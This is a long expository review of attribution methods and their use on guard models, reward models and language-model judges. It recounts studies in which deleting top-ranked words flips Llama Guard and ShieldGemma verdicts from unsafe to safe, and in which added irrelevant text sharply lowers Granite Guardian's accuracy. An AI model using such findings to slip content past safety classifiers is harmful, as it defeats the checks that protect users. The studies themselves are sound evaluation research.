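A gradient measures how fast the score changes as the numbers that represent a token change slightly. It takes little compute to calculate, but it only describes how the score behaves very close to the actual input. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline, such as a text made of mask tokens, to the actual input. The resulting attributions sum to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's.

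A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, averages over every order in which the tokens could be added to an empty input:

Shapley value of token i = average of [f(tokens before i, plus i) − f(tokens before i)]

The Shapley value measures a token's average contribution across many partial inputs, not just its contribution to the full one. Twenty tokens can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so software such as SHAP estimates the average from a sample or by other shortcuts.

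LIME, another common method, masks random groups of tokens and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. Policy capturing similarly fits a weighted sum to an expert's judgments.

Picking the features with the highest attribution scores is not a reliable way to find a small set that preserves a classifier's answer. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared several methods, limiting each to about 1,000 runs. In nine of ten comparisons, trying random subsets and keeping the best one preserved the model's confidence better than taking LIME's top tokens.

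### Five words, any of which is enough

A five-word version of the earlier two-keyword guard shows how these methods differ. One classifier fires if a text contains any of five words, and a second fires only if it contains all five. The first classifier uses all five words, although any one of them is enough to make it fire. On a text that contains all five, both classifiers fire with a score of 1.

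Computing gradients requires a smooth score, so let sᵢ be the strength of word i, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The first classifier's score becomes 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s₅), and the second's becomes s₁ × s₂ × … × s₅.

| Method | Fires on any of the five | Fires only on all five |
|---|---|---|
| Masking one word at a time | 0 for every word | 1 for each of the five |
| Gradient at the full text | 0 for every word | 1 for each of the five |
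| Integrated gradients | 0.2 for each of the five | 0.2 for each of the five |
| Shapley values | 0.2 for each of the five | 0.2 for each of the five |
| Input reduction | One of the five words | All five words |
| Sufficient input subsets | Five subsets of one word | One subset of five words |

Masking one word at a time finds no word that the first classifier relies on, as with two keywords. Input reduction deletes words until only one of the five is left, and its tie-breaking rule determines which one. A reader could conclude from the remaining word that the classifier looks for a single word.

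The Shapley values divide the credit equally among the five words. When words are added in random order, only the first of the five switches the classifier on, and each has a one-in-five chance of being first. The effective number of words calculated from these values is 5. But the second classifier has the same values, because only the last of the five words added switches it on. Shapley values alone therefore can't show whether one word is enough or all five are necessary, but combining them with the results of single-word masking distinguishes the two classifiers.

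Sufficient input subsets give the full answer here, but the method can miss alternatives that share a word because its subsets can't overlap. Suppose a classifier fires on "make" together with either "bomb" or "gun", and a text contains all three words. The search might return "make" and "gun" first. With "make" now masked, "bomb" can't trigger the classifier, so the search stops without reporting it. All of these methods can report only words that occur in the text, so finding all five triggers may take many texts.

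### Whether stripped inputs are a fair test

A question reduced to "did", or an image with 95% of its pixels blank, is unlike anything in the model's training data. Sara Hooker and colleagues argued that a drop in performance after deletion is therefore ambiguous, because either the lost information or the strangeness of the input could have caused it. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because the model has to give some answer to a strange input, and that answer may not reflect what it uses in ordinary ones.

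Hase and colleagues disagree that the cause is ambiguous. For a particular trained model, they argue, replacing the features caused the change, and asking what would have happened with familiar inputs means asking about a different model. They object to unfamiliar inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, while its response to such inputs depends partly on its random starting weights and its designers' choices. As an example, they imagine a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never occurred in training, so every importance score depends on a prediction the model was never trained to make.

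Their remedy is to add stripped copies of the training texts, each keeping a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on stripped texts. In the minimal-input test on SNLI, models received only the best tokens that a search could find. The confidence of ordinary models then rose by 1.7 points on average, while that of models trained on stripped texts fell by 14.2 points. A few SNLI words had therefore seemed sufficient partly because stripped inputs were unfamiliar to the ordinary models. On four other datasets, the training made little difference to this measure.

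If random starting weights determined which remnants worked, models trained from different starts should have different remnants. Longpre and colleagues found that the remnants of such models overlapped by 57% on average, compared with 14% for random deletions. But the image remnants that Carter and colleagues found did not transfer between networks, so the objection seems stronger for their results.

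Carter and colleagues reply that the remnants contain real statistical patterns. They trained new networks on only the 5% remnants, and a new ResNet18 classified 95.0% of the test remnants correctly. The remnants were no longer unfamiliar inputs, but the first network's classification of the full image had determined which pixels were kept, so their arrangement may reveal that classification to the new network. The arrangement of randomly chosen pixels can't reveal it, and networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached 50% to 54% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing but far below 95%.

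Some deletions leave an input that still looks fairly normal. Feng and colleagues give the example of "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", asked about a passage that also says where the Panthers practised. Input reduction first removes "Broncos", which leaves almost an English sentence, but nobody could tell which team the question is about. The model stayed about as confident in the Broncos' location. This is better evidence of a fault than its answer to a single leftover word.

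### Deletion tests on safety decisions and reward models

Few researchers have searched for minimal inputs to judges or guard models. Recent studies mostly remove one token, a fixed share of the words, or a large block of text.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, use single-token masking to find words that make a reasoning model refuse requests. They start with a harmful request and the model's existing refusal, replace one token of the request with a neutral mask, and compute the average change in the log-probability of the refusal's tokens. The absolute value of this change is the masked token's sensitivity score.

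Because the refusal is fixed, the model can score all of the refusal's tokens in one forward pass without generating text. A request of L tokens needs L + 1 passes, one for the original and one for each masked version. A 30-token request needs 31 passes, compared with 465 for step 1 of the subset search. Liu and colleagues average the scores over three prompt formats, which triples the number of passes.

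Another model then writes harmless requests that contain the highest-scoring tokens, and these are added to the safety training. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced refusals of harmless requests from 48.7% to 28.0%. Randomly selected tokens reduced them to 35.3%, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on the scores. The scores helped more with preserving safety. The model resisted 90.2% of harmful requests after standard training, 85.9% with tokens chosen by masking and 80.2% with random ones.

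If a request contains several words that would each cause a refusal, masking one at a time may give them all low scores, as in the five-word example. The method also holds the model's written reasoning fixed, so if that reasoning repeats the masked word, the score will understate the word's influence.

In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) trained a separate model to find the words that make a conversation unsafe. They deleted the 15% of the user's words that it ranked highest and ran Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, again. The verdict changed from unsafe to safe in 50.6% of 926 conversations, compared with 17.7% when they deleted random words and 7.2% when they deleted suspicious-looking vocabulary. Deleting the top-ranked 20% of words raised the figure to 60.8%. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, changed its verdict in 28.7% of conversations when they deleted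 the top-ranked 15%.

These deletions test whether the selected words are necessary, not whether they are sufficient. When the verdict did not change, the remaining text may have contained other evidence for it, or the ranking may have missed the words that mattered.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) reveal a prompt to several guard models from left to right, rather than deleting words from it, and record the probability of an "unsafe" verdict at each step. This reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because every partial prompt is the beginning of a normal one. In their example, the phrase "credit card details" dominates the verdict, and moving it can reverse the decision.

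In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing a larger block of the input. They used reward models to pick the best of several solutions to mathematics problems, with and without the question. In one test, a single solution per problem gave an average accuracy of 64.4%. Picking the best of 16 raised it to 66.5% with the question in the reward model's input and 66.1% without it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that the question matters little.

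Their other results are less clear-cut. When a weaker model wrote eight solutions per problem, having the reward model pick one raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2% with the question and to 32.2% without it. Removing half of the solution's steps lowered accuracy by about as much as removing the question. When the reward model saw a question from a different problem, accuracy fell to 24.0%, slightly worse than with no selection, so the reward model does use the question when it is present. A solution usually repeats the quantities in the problem, which partly makes up for a missing question but conflicts with a wrong one.

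## Predicting 21 language-model judges from 87 attributes

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language-model judges to compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity or correctness. Attributes like these belong to a whole answer, so researchers can't test them by deleting words. The team used policy capturing to predict each judge's overall choices from the attribute comparisons, and got about 82% right. The fitted weights are spread over dozens of attributes, but many attributes overlap, so the spread doesn't show how many cues a judge uses.

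### Perception and prioritization

The data are 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources, including chatbot conversations, summaries and benchmark questions. The judges come from seven model families, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama but not GPT, Claude or Gemini. They have between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters.

Each judge chose the better answer in each pair. In separate calls, it also chose the answer with more of a single attribute, such as verbosity, empathy or final-answer correctness. Repeating this for all 87 attributes, with each pair shown in both orders, took 182.7 million calls across the 21 judges.

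A reading of an attribute counts only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders. The reading d is then +1 if answer A has more of the attribute and −1 if answer B does. If the judge gives no clear answer, or changes its answer with the order, d is 0. For each judge, a logistic regression predicts the overall choice from these readings:

P(judge chooses A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

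The function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability, and b allows for a general lean towards one side. Cao and colleagues call the readings d the judge's perception and the weights w its prioritization. Two judges may pick different winners because they read the attributes differently, weight them differently, or both.

In one version of the fit, the largest positive weight for any judge is 0.52, for Gemma-4-31B on instruction adherence. If A follows the instructions better and b and all other readings are 0, the fitted model predicts a 63% chance that the judge prefers A. If A also has the better strategy (weight 0.41) and the more correct final answer (0.33), the chance rises to 78%. The fitted model therefore makes a confident prediction only when several attributes favour the same answer.

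### How well the model predicts

Cao and colleagues excluded the two smallest judges from most of this analysis because both picked the second answer about 80% of the time when comparing attributes. For the other 19, the model correctly predicted an average of 82.2% of choices on pairs it was not fitted to. Accuracy ranged from 71.8% for a small DeepSeek model to 87.0% for Gemma-4-31B. Any two of the 19 judges agreed on the winner about 77% of the time, so another judge's verdict is nearly as good a predictor as the 87 readings.

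The missing 18% is hard to explain. Each judge made its overall choice only once, in one order, so nobody knows how often it would have repeated that choice. Some of the errors may come from randomness or position bias, and some from qualities not on the list.

Each judge's weights are stable. When Cao and colleagues fitted them separately on two halves of the data, the two sets had a correlation r of between 0.837 and 0.973. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), estimates the reliability of weights fitted to all the data at 0.911 to 0.986. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609. In a simulation in which all the judges had the same true weights, estimation error lowered the correlation only to 0.944, so the judges' weights do differ.

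The differences have little effect on the predictions, though. When Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%. A model that predicts a judge's choices well may therefore still have the wrong weights for that judge, as is also true of models of human experts.

Some weights do match the judges' behaviour on harder cases. Mistral-Small-24B was the only judge whose largest positive weight was on formatting. The data include 1,146 pairs from the RM-Bench benchmark in which the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is longer and more heavily formatted. On the test portion of these pairs, Mistral-Small-24B chose the correct answer 29.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, while Kimi-K3 chose it 83.6% of the time. The answers also differ in length, so this doesn't isolate formatting as the cause.

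### Why judges pick different winners

When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on which answer had more of an attribute in 85.9% of comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. In one example, a user asks for the best home workout routine. One answer lists exercises, while the other says the best routine depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer. The 19 judges preferred the list 11 to 8. All 19 rated the list more specific, and all 18 with a consistent reading rated the other answer more insightful. Cao and colleagues call this a "hidden consensus" and conclude that judges often detect the same qualities but prioritize them differently.

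The 85.9% covers only attributes that each judge read the same way in both orders, which was 22% of the possible comparisons. With a single reading from each judge, agreement between judges who chose different winners falls to 69.5%. Across all pairs, single readings of attributes agree 76.5% of the time and overall choices 76.7%, so judges no longer agree more on attributes than on overall choices. Cao and colleagues report this check and limit their claim to readings that both judges make consistently.

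Judges also agree less about some of the attributes that matter most, so many disagreements about the winner are partly about which answer is true. Among all 21 judges, those who chose different winners agreed 92.5% of the time on which answer was more verbose, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate.

When two judges had at least 20 consistent readings in common and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, which is better evidence that judges have different priorities. With at least 40 such readings in common, the figure falls to 7.5%. Some of these differences may be noise, since each judge chose only once.

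### How concentrated the weights are

To compare judges, Cao and colleagues divide each judge's weights by their average absolute value, so that the absolute values of its 87 weights add up to 87. They list the average weight across the 19 judges for eight attributes: final-answer correctness 4.29, strategy quality 3.20, instruction adherence 2.45, constraint satisfaction 2.32, calibration 1.92, insightfulness 1.39, hallucination rate −2.24 and harmfulness −5.71. The absolute values of these averages add up to 23.5, or 27% of the total weight, compared with 9% if all 87 attributes had equal weight. The true share may be higher, because positive and negative weights from different judges partly cancel in an average.

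Cao and colleagues chose these eight as illustrations, but they also rank all 87 attributes by the average size of their weights across the 21 judges. The top ten account for 30% of the total weight, the top 24 for half, and the bottom 44 for 30%. By Lopes's formula, the effective number is 87²/136.6, or about 55 attributes. Averaging across judges evens out the weights, so the number for a typical single judge would be lower.

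A large weight has no effect on pairs where the attribute's reading is 0. A rough estimate of an attribute's influence on a typical choice is therefore its average weight multiplied by the share of pairs in which judges gave it a consistent reading.

| Attribute | Average size of weight | Pairs with a consistent reading | Weight × share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.37 | 13% | 0.68 |
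| Final-answer correctness | 3.94 | 35% | 1.38 |
| Strategy quality | 2.96 | 54% | 1.60 |
| Hallucination rate | 2.30 | 31% | 0.71 |
| Instruction adherence | 2.28 | 50% | 1.13 |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 65% | 0.52 |
| Depth | 0.27 | 59% | 0.16 |

Harmfulness has the largest weight, but its typical influence is less than half that of strategy quality because most pairs have no clear difference in harm. Harmfulness might decide most verdicts in a set of dangerous requests.

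The figure of 55 is probably inflated. The smallest weights, such as depth's, are hard to distinguish from estimation error. The regression also includes an L2 penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which tends to spread weight over overlapping attributes. Suppose a judge responds only to the amount of detail, and the list contains five nearly identical measures of it. A single weight of 1 has a penalty of 1, while five weights of 0.2 make the same prediction with a penalty of 5 × 0.04, or 0.2. The regression will therefore assign five small weights even though the judge uses one cue. The actual list includes detail level, depth, breadth, elaboration and explanatory depth.

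On the other hand, a single attribute can stand for many cues. A judge may have to use most of both texts to decide which answer has the better strategy, so the 55 is not a count of input features.

### Predictions from fewer attributes

A more direct test would be to predict the judges' choices from a handful of attributes and measure how much accuracy is lost. Cao and colleagues report fits with 6, 12 and 87 attributes, but these predict reference labels instead of the judge's own choices. Depending on the source, the labels come from people, other AI models or a benchmark's answer key. Cao and colleagues wanted to adapt a judge to an outside standard by keeping its readings of the attributes and changing their weights.

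| Judge | Its own choices | 6 attributes | 12 attributes | 87 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 68.58% | 69.15% | 69.49% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 70.94% | 71.25% | 71.58% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.26% | 74.21% | 74.29% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 70.69% | 71.59% | 72.04% |

For Qwen3.5-27B, a weighted sum of the judge's readings on six attributes comes within about one percentage point of the agreement with the reference labels reached using all 87. With twelve attributes, it comes within a tenth of a point. A few readings therefore contain nearly all the information about the labels that a weighted sum can extract from the full list. But Cao and colleagues selected the six separately for each of the 17 sources, so a single set of six for all sources might do worse.

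Qwen3.5-27B's six-attribute weights and its full set of weights are almost equally accurate, but their cosine similarity is only 0.57, where 1 would mean they were proportional. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what the weights are. These results also don't show how many attributes Qwen3.5-27B uses when it makes its own choice.

Cao and colleagues also found that when two judges agreed on at least five of the ten attributes with the largest weights, and disagreed on none of the ten, they chose different winners in 8.3% of cases. The rate was 7.5% for judges who agreed on at least 40 of all 87 attributes. A few important attributes may therefore predict a judge's choice about as well as a long list does. But the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and pairs with so many clear differences may be easier to judge.

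Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, predicted judges' own choices from a shorter list of 32 features. They collected verdicts from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and extracted the features from the embeddings instead of asking the judges about attributes.

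Features extracted without using the verdicts predicted a judge's choices with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.67. With the most interpretable method, 18 of the 32 features had a description in words that passed a test on new examples. Features taken from a neural network trained to predict the verdicts raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six of them had a reliable description. A network trained this way has already combined many properties of the text into something close to a verdict, so its 32 features are not 32 separate cues. The easily described features leave most of the judges' behaviour unexplained.

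### Attribute ratings from the judge itself

JudgeProfile explains a judge's choices using that judge's own ratings. A judge that likes an answer might rate it higher on everything, as people do in the halo effect. Unlike in Lerman and Dover's study, the judge couldn't adjust a rating to fit a verdict it had just given, because each rating came from a separate call. But asking which answer has the better strategy is similar to asking which answer is better.

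Cao and colleagues also fitted each judge's choices to the majority rating of each attribute across all 19 judges. Accuracy hardly changed, at 82.0%, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's idiosyncratic ratings. It could still depend on a halo effect that the judges share. Only measurements made without the judges, such as word counts or checked answers, could rule that out.

The regression also gives each attribute a single weight across all pairs. A judge may rely on correctness in a mathematics problem and ignore it in a request for a poem, and the regression would estimate a weight in between. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that judges may combine attributes in ways a weighted sum can't express. They also screened the pairs beforehand using readings from Qwen3.5-27B that stayed the same in both orders. This may have favoured pairs with clear differences, which are easier to predict.

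### Rules in words

A list of rules can express some combinations that a weighted sum can't, such as a violent phrase that matters only outside a recipe. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, developed a method called GloVE that condenses the verdicts of a guard model into such rules. It starts with explanations of single verdicts, which come from a second method, CLoVE. In one example, a guard model wrongly labels the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. The two methods then work as follows:

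1. A language model proposes concepts that support each possible verdict, such as "distressing imagery" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless.
2. LIME finds the words that push the guard towards each verdict. Here they are "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
3. Another language model discards any concept that these words don't support. The remaining concepts form an explanation: harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and genuine inquiry.
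4. GloVE groups similar concepts from many such explanations and proposes common labels for each group. A separate program picks the label that the most concepts in the group imply. GloVE repeats this step until a smaller set of rules is left.

Gajcin and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of texts on which the rules give the same verdict as the guard. They tested the method on Llama Guard and on Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, and compared it with GELPE, an older method that builds a decision tree from individual words. Fidelity was highest, up to 0.98, on datasets such as HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which contain only harmful requests. Rules that labeled every text harmful would also score well on these datasets if the guard flags nearly everything, so datasets that mix harmful and harmless texts are a better test.

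| Dataset | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, word rules | Llama Guard, GloVE | Llama Guard, word rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

GloVE describes Granite Guardian better than the word rules do. For Llama Guard, neither method is clearly better on this measure, although the word rules have a very low F1 on three of the four datasets. The scores also seem to vary between runs, since GloVE's fidelity for Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod was 0.83 in one set of results and 0.74 in another.

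Gajcin and colleagues consider it a strength that GloVE's rules withstand paraphrasing. When they added unrelated text before and after each OpenAIMod example, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. Such rules might make a better filter, but they describe Granite Guardian less well, because an operator who relied on them would not expect it to fail when someone adds irrelevant text.

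The rules didn't help people much either. Eighteen employees of the researchers' organisation each saw one of the two kinds of rules and predicted the guard's verdicts on ten prompts. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with word rules 58%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A short list of rules also doesn't mean that the guard uses few features, because deciding whether a text contains "violent language" may require reading all of it.

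### Length as a single predictor

Length is the cue researchers most often suspect of deciding judges' preferences, and it is easy to measure. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) traces the concern to 2023, when researchers found that reward models could learn to score longer answers higher even if the extra text didn't help. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that GPT-4, used as a judge, also favoured longer answers of similar quality. Another 2024 analysis argued that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, length is partly a proxy for something judges should reward.

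Length can still predict verdicts well. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 news articles and four judges compare the summaries. Always choosing the longer summary would have predicted 74% of the verdicts in which the judge picked a winner. JudgeProfile reached 82% accuracy using 87 attributes, though on more varied material.

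Zarei and colleagues then made the models rewrite their summaries until each had about a tenth as many words as its article. The average length difference between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell from 74% to 57%. They conclude that the rewriting removed most of the length bias. But length can't predict much when it barely varies, so the drop doesn't show how much of the 74% was due to length. The longer drafts may also have included more of the facts.

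In other studies, the preference for longer answers varies with the judge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human annotators and found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B favoured longer answers more than people did, by 11.3 and 9.9 percentage points. Two smaller models favoured them slightly less than people did. When people called a comparison a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five usually chose a complete answer over a truncated one, which is the correct choice.

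*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna, a more recent judge, slightly prefers shorter answers. When two answers are otherwise evenly matched, increasing one answer's relative length by one standard deviation lowers its chance of winning from 50% to between 46% and 48%.

The size of the length bias also depends on how researchers measure it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on one benchmark and found a bias below 0.011 in all of them. The largest was GPT-4o-mini's, at 0.010, although the same model had one of the strongest biases in *PRIMEAPE*. *Reliability without Validity* used a single set of instructions and one measure of length difference, and warns against generalising from the result.

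In JudgeProfile, verbosity ranks only 43rd of the 87 attributes by weight. But conciseness ranks 18th, and several other attributes, such as informativeness and detail level, tend to rise with length. The regression may have divided the effect of length among these attributes, so verbosity's low rank doesn't show that length has little effect on these judges' decisions.

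## Whether separate rubric scores are separate judgments

Cao and colleagues fitted their attribute weights to ratings that each came from a separate call. Developers often ask a judge for several scores in a single call instead. They give it a rubric, which *Autorubric* (2026) defines as a set of criteria with descriptions of performance levels, and the judge returns a score for each criterion and an overall grade. These scores may reflect separate judgments or a single judgment reported several times.

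Whether rubric scores are separate judgments matters to an operator who accepts an answer only if it passes every criterion. Suppose a bad answer has a 20% chance of passing each of five criteria. It passes all five about 0.03% of the time if the judgments are independent, but 20% of the time if they all reflect the same overall impression.

Halo is the influence of a rater's general impression on the scores for particular criteria. Factor collapse occurs when scores for supposedly different criteria rise and fall together so closely that they amount to one score. Halo can cause factor collapse, but so can a set of texts in which the good ones are good on every criterion.

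### Predicting the overall grade from its parts

A judge is compositional if it builds its overall grade from its scores on the criteria. The table compares a compositional judge with two others. All three score five criteria, including grammar, and give an overall grade.

| How the judge works | Correlation between criterion scores | Do they predict the overall grade? | Effect of damaging only the grammar |
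|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each criterion separately and averages the scores | Same as between the qualities themselves | Yes | The grammar score falls, and the overall grade falls by a fifth as much |
| Forms one impression and reports it six times | Very high | Yes | All six scores fall, or none does |
| Scores each criterion separately but bases the overall grade on something else | Same as between the qualities themselves | Not necessarily | Only the grammar score falls |

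Predicting the overall grade accurately from the criterion scores therefore doesn't show that a judge is compositional. Suppose a judge forms one impression and gives five criterion scores and an overall grade, each equal to that impression plus a little random noise. If any two of these six scores have a correlation of 0.8, the average of the five criterion scores explains 76% of the variance in the overall grade. If the correlation is 0.95, the average explains 94%.

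Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?* (2026), found explained variances in almost exactly this range, from 0.755 to 0.934. They tested four models with three prompts each on four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. They also damaged one trait of a text at a time and found that judges with predictable overall scores did not necessarily respond to the damage. They conclude that being able to break a score down into parts is weak evidence that the judge reasoned from those parts.

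They also compared the traits' order of importance for judges and for people. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between −0.07 and 0.20. At 0.20, judges and people put 60% of the pairs of traits in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of this mismatch may be estimation error, because weights fitted to strongly correlated scores are imprecise.

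The structure of the rubric explained 38.4% of the variance in how compositional the judges' behaviour was, while the choice of model explained 2.2%. A developer who wants separate judgments may therefore gain more from rewriting the rubric than from switching models. But the four datasets also contain different kinds of text, which may account for some of the 38.4%.

### Chatbot answers scored on five criteria

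*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. The judge compares a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It then considers how much each criterion should matter for the question and gives an overall verdict, all in one reply. It is instructed not to mix criteria.

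They measured schematic adherence as the share of variance in overall verdicts that the five criterion scores explain. They fitted both a weighted sum and a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever fit better.

| Judge | Variance in overall verdicts that the criteria don't explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
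| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The flexible formula improved the fit by only two to four percentage points, so the judges were not simply combining the criteria in pairs. Part of DeepSeek's result comes from a technical fault. Feuer and colleagues could not extract 13% to 17% of its criterion scores in the two settings behind these figures, and counted those as "no preference". Failures at that rate can account for only a small part of the 90%, so most of the variation in DeepSeek's overall verdicts must come from something other than its criterion scores, perhaps chance or a quality the rubric doesn't list.

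When Feuer and colleagues used a system similar to chess ratings to rank models from GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. They argue that the ranking hides the inconsistency in individual verdicts. This is plausible, but each group contained only 10 to 12 models, and five unrelated measures would explain about half of the variance by chance with so few models.

The criterion scores were hard to tell apart. Most pairs had a rank correlation above 0.93, a pattern Feuer and colleagues call factor collapse. Conciseness was the main exception, partly because judges seemed to ignore it in their overall verdicts.

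These correlations don't show how much of the collapse comes from the halo effect. The models compared ranged from a 2022 model with 125 million parameters to GPT-4, and GPT-4's answers are likely to be better on nearly every criterion. The rubric's criteria also overlap. Its definition of correctness includes following instructions about style, and its instructions to judges state that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

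Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness or style alone. The scores changed considerably but the ranking of models hardly did, so they conclude that scoring everything at once did not cause the failures. The test doesn't rule out a halo effect, because a much better model will rank higher whether or not a judge's score on one criterion influences its scores on the others.

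### A reply from test theory

Feuer and colleagues also calculated Cronbach's alpha for each criterion. Alpha measures internal consistency, here how far the scores on different questions agree about which models are better. It was about 0.90 or higher for completeness, correctness and style. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that such statistics may describe the texts more than the judge.

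Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts that the answer might contain. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each fact as present or absent. In the 180 answers with usable output, it marked 4.72% of the facts incorrectly. Zhu then calculated KR-20, the version of alpha for yes-or-no verdicts, which is high when answers that contain one fact tend to contain the others. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so if it were used as a reliability score, a judge that made no errors would score almost the same as this one.

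In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the number of facts varied between answers. The judge's errors also tended to occur together, which raised its apparent consistency. KR-20 would have averaged 0.47 if the errors had been independent.

Zhu does not accuse Feuer and colleagues of this misreading. They compared judges on the same benchmark, so differences between the texts can't explain differences between the judges. But alpha may still rank the judges wrongly, because correlated errors can raise it. Zhu's reply does not affect their results on schematic adherence.

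Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on correct verdicts too. The same check would help with correlations between criteria, but Arena-Hard Auto has no correct scores for style or completeness, so it is unclear how strongly an ideal judge's scores would correlate.

### Halo in essay scores

Good writers tend to be good at several things, so even a perfect marker's scores are correlated. If the true correlation between grammar and argument is 0.6, a perfect marker's scores will also have a correlation of 0.6, without any halo effect. Suppose another marker's errors have 40% as much variance as the true qualities, and half of that error variance comes from a general impression that shifts both scores equally. This marker's scores have a correlation of 0.57, slightly lower than the perfect marker's, despite a considerable halo effect.

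Researchers therefore look for halo in the errors. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this in a preregistered study. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on five competencies. Each judge scored every essay three times. A statistical model then predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies.

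The judges' raw scores on different competencies had average correlations of 0.48 to 0.79. Their residual halo, the correlation that remains after accounting for essay quality, averaged 0.264. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and all six Claude models were between 0.15 and 0.22. Differences in essay quality can therefore explain most of the raw correlation.

Sunkavalli's registered test compared the judges' halo with that of trained human raters on two sets of English essays. The human raters had residual halo of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, with a combined baseline of 0.148. The judges' average exceeded this baseline by slightly more than the 0.10 the test required. But the judges and the human raters scored different essays, in different languages, with different rubrics.

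When Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the people, and fitted one model to all the scores for each set, the result reversed.

| Essay set | Residual halo of 11 judges | Judges' median | Residual halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. But the same human scores gave values of 0.00 to 0.26 earlier and 0.36 to 0.59 here, so the measure depends heavily on which other raters are in the model.

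One likely reason is that the model estimates an essay's quality from all the scores, and the 11 judges outnumbered the two people. If a person liked an essay more than the judges did, all of that person's scores would be above the model's prediction. This would be measured as halo even if the person had considered each trait separately. Human scores were also in the minority on the Brazilian essays, and their residual halo there was 0.48, higher than that of 11 of the 12 judges.

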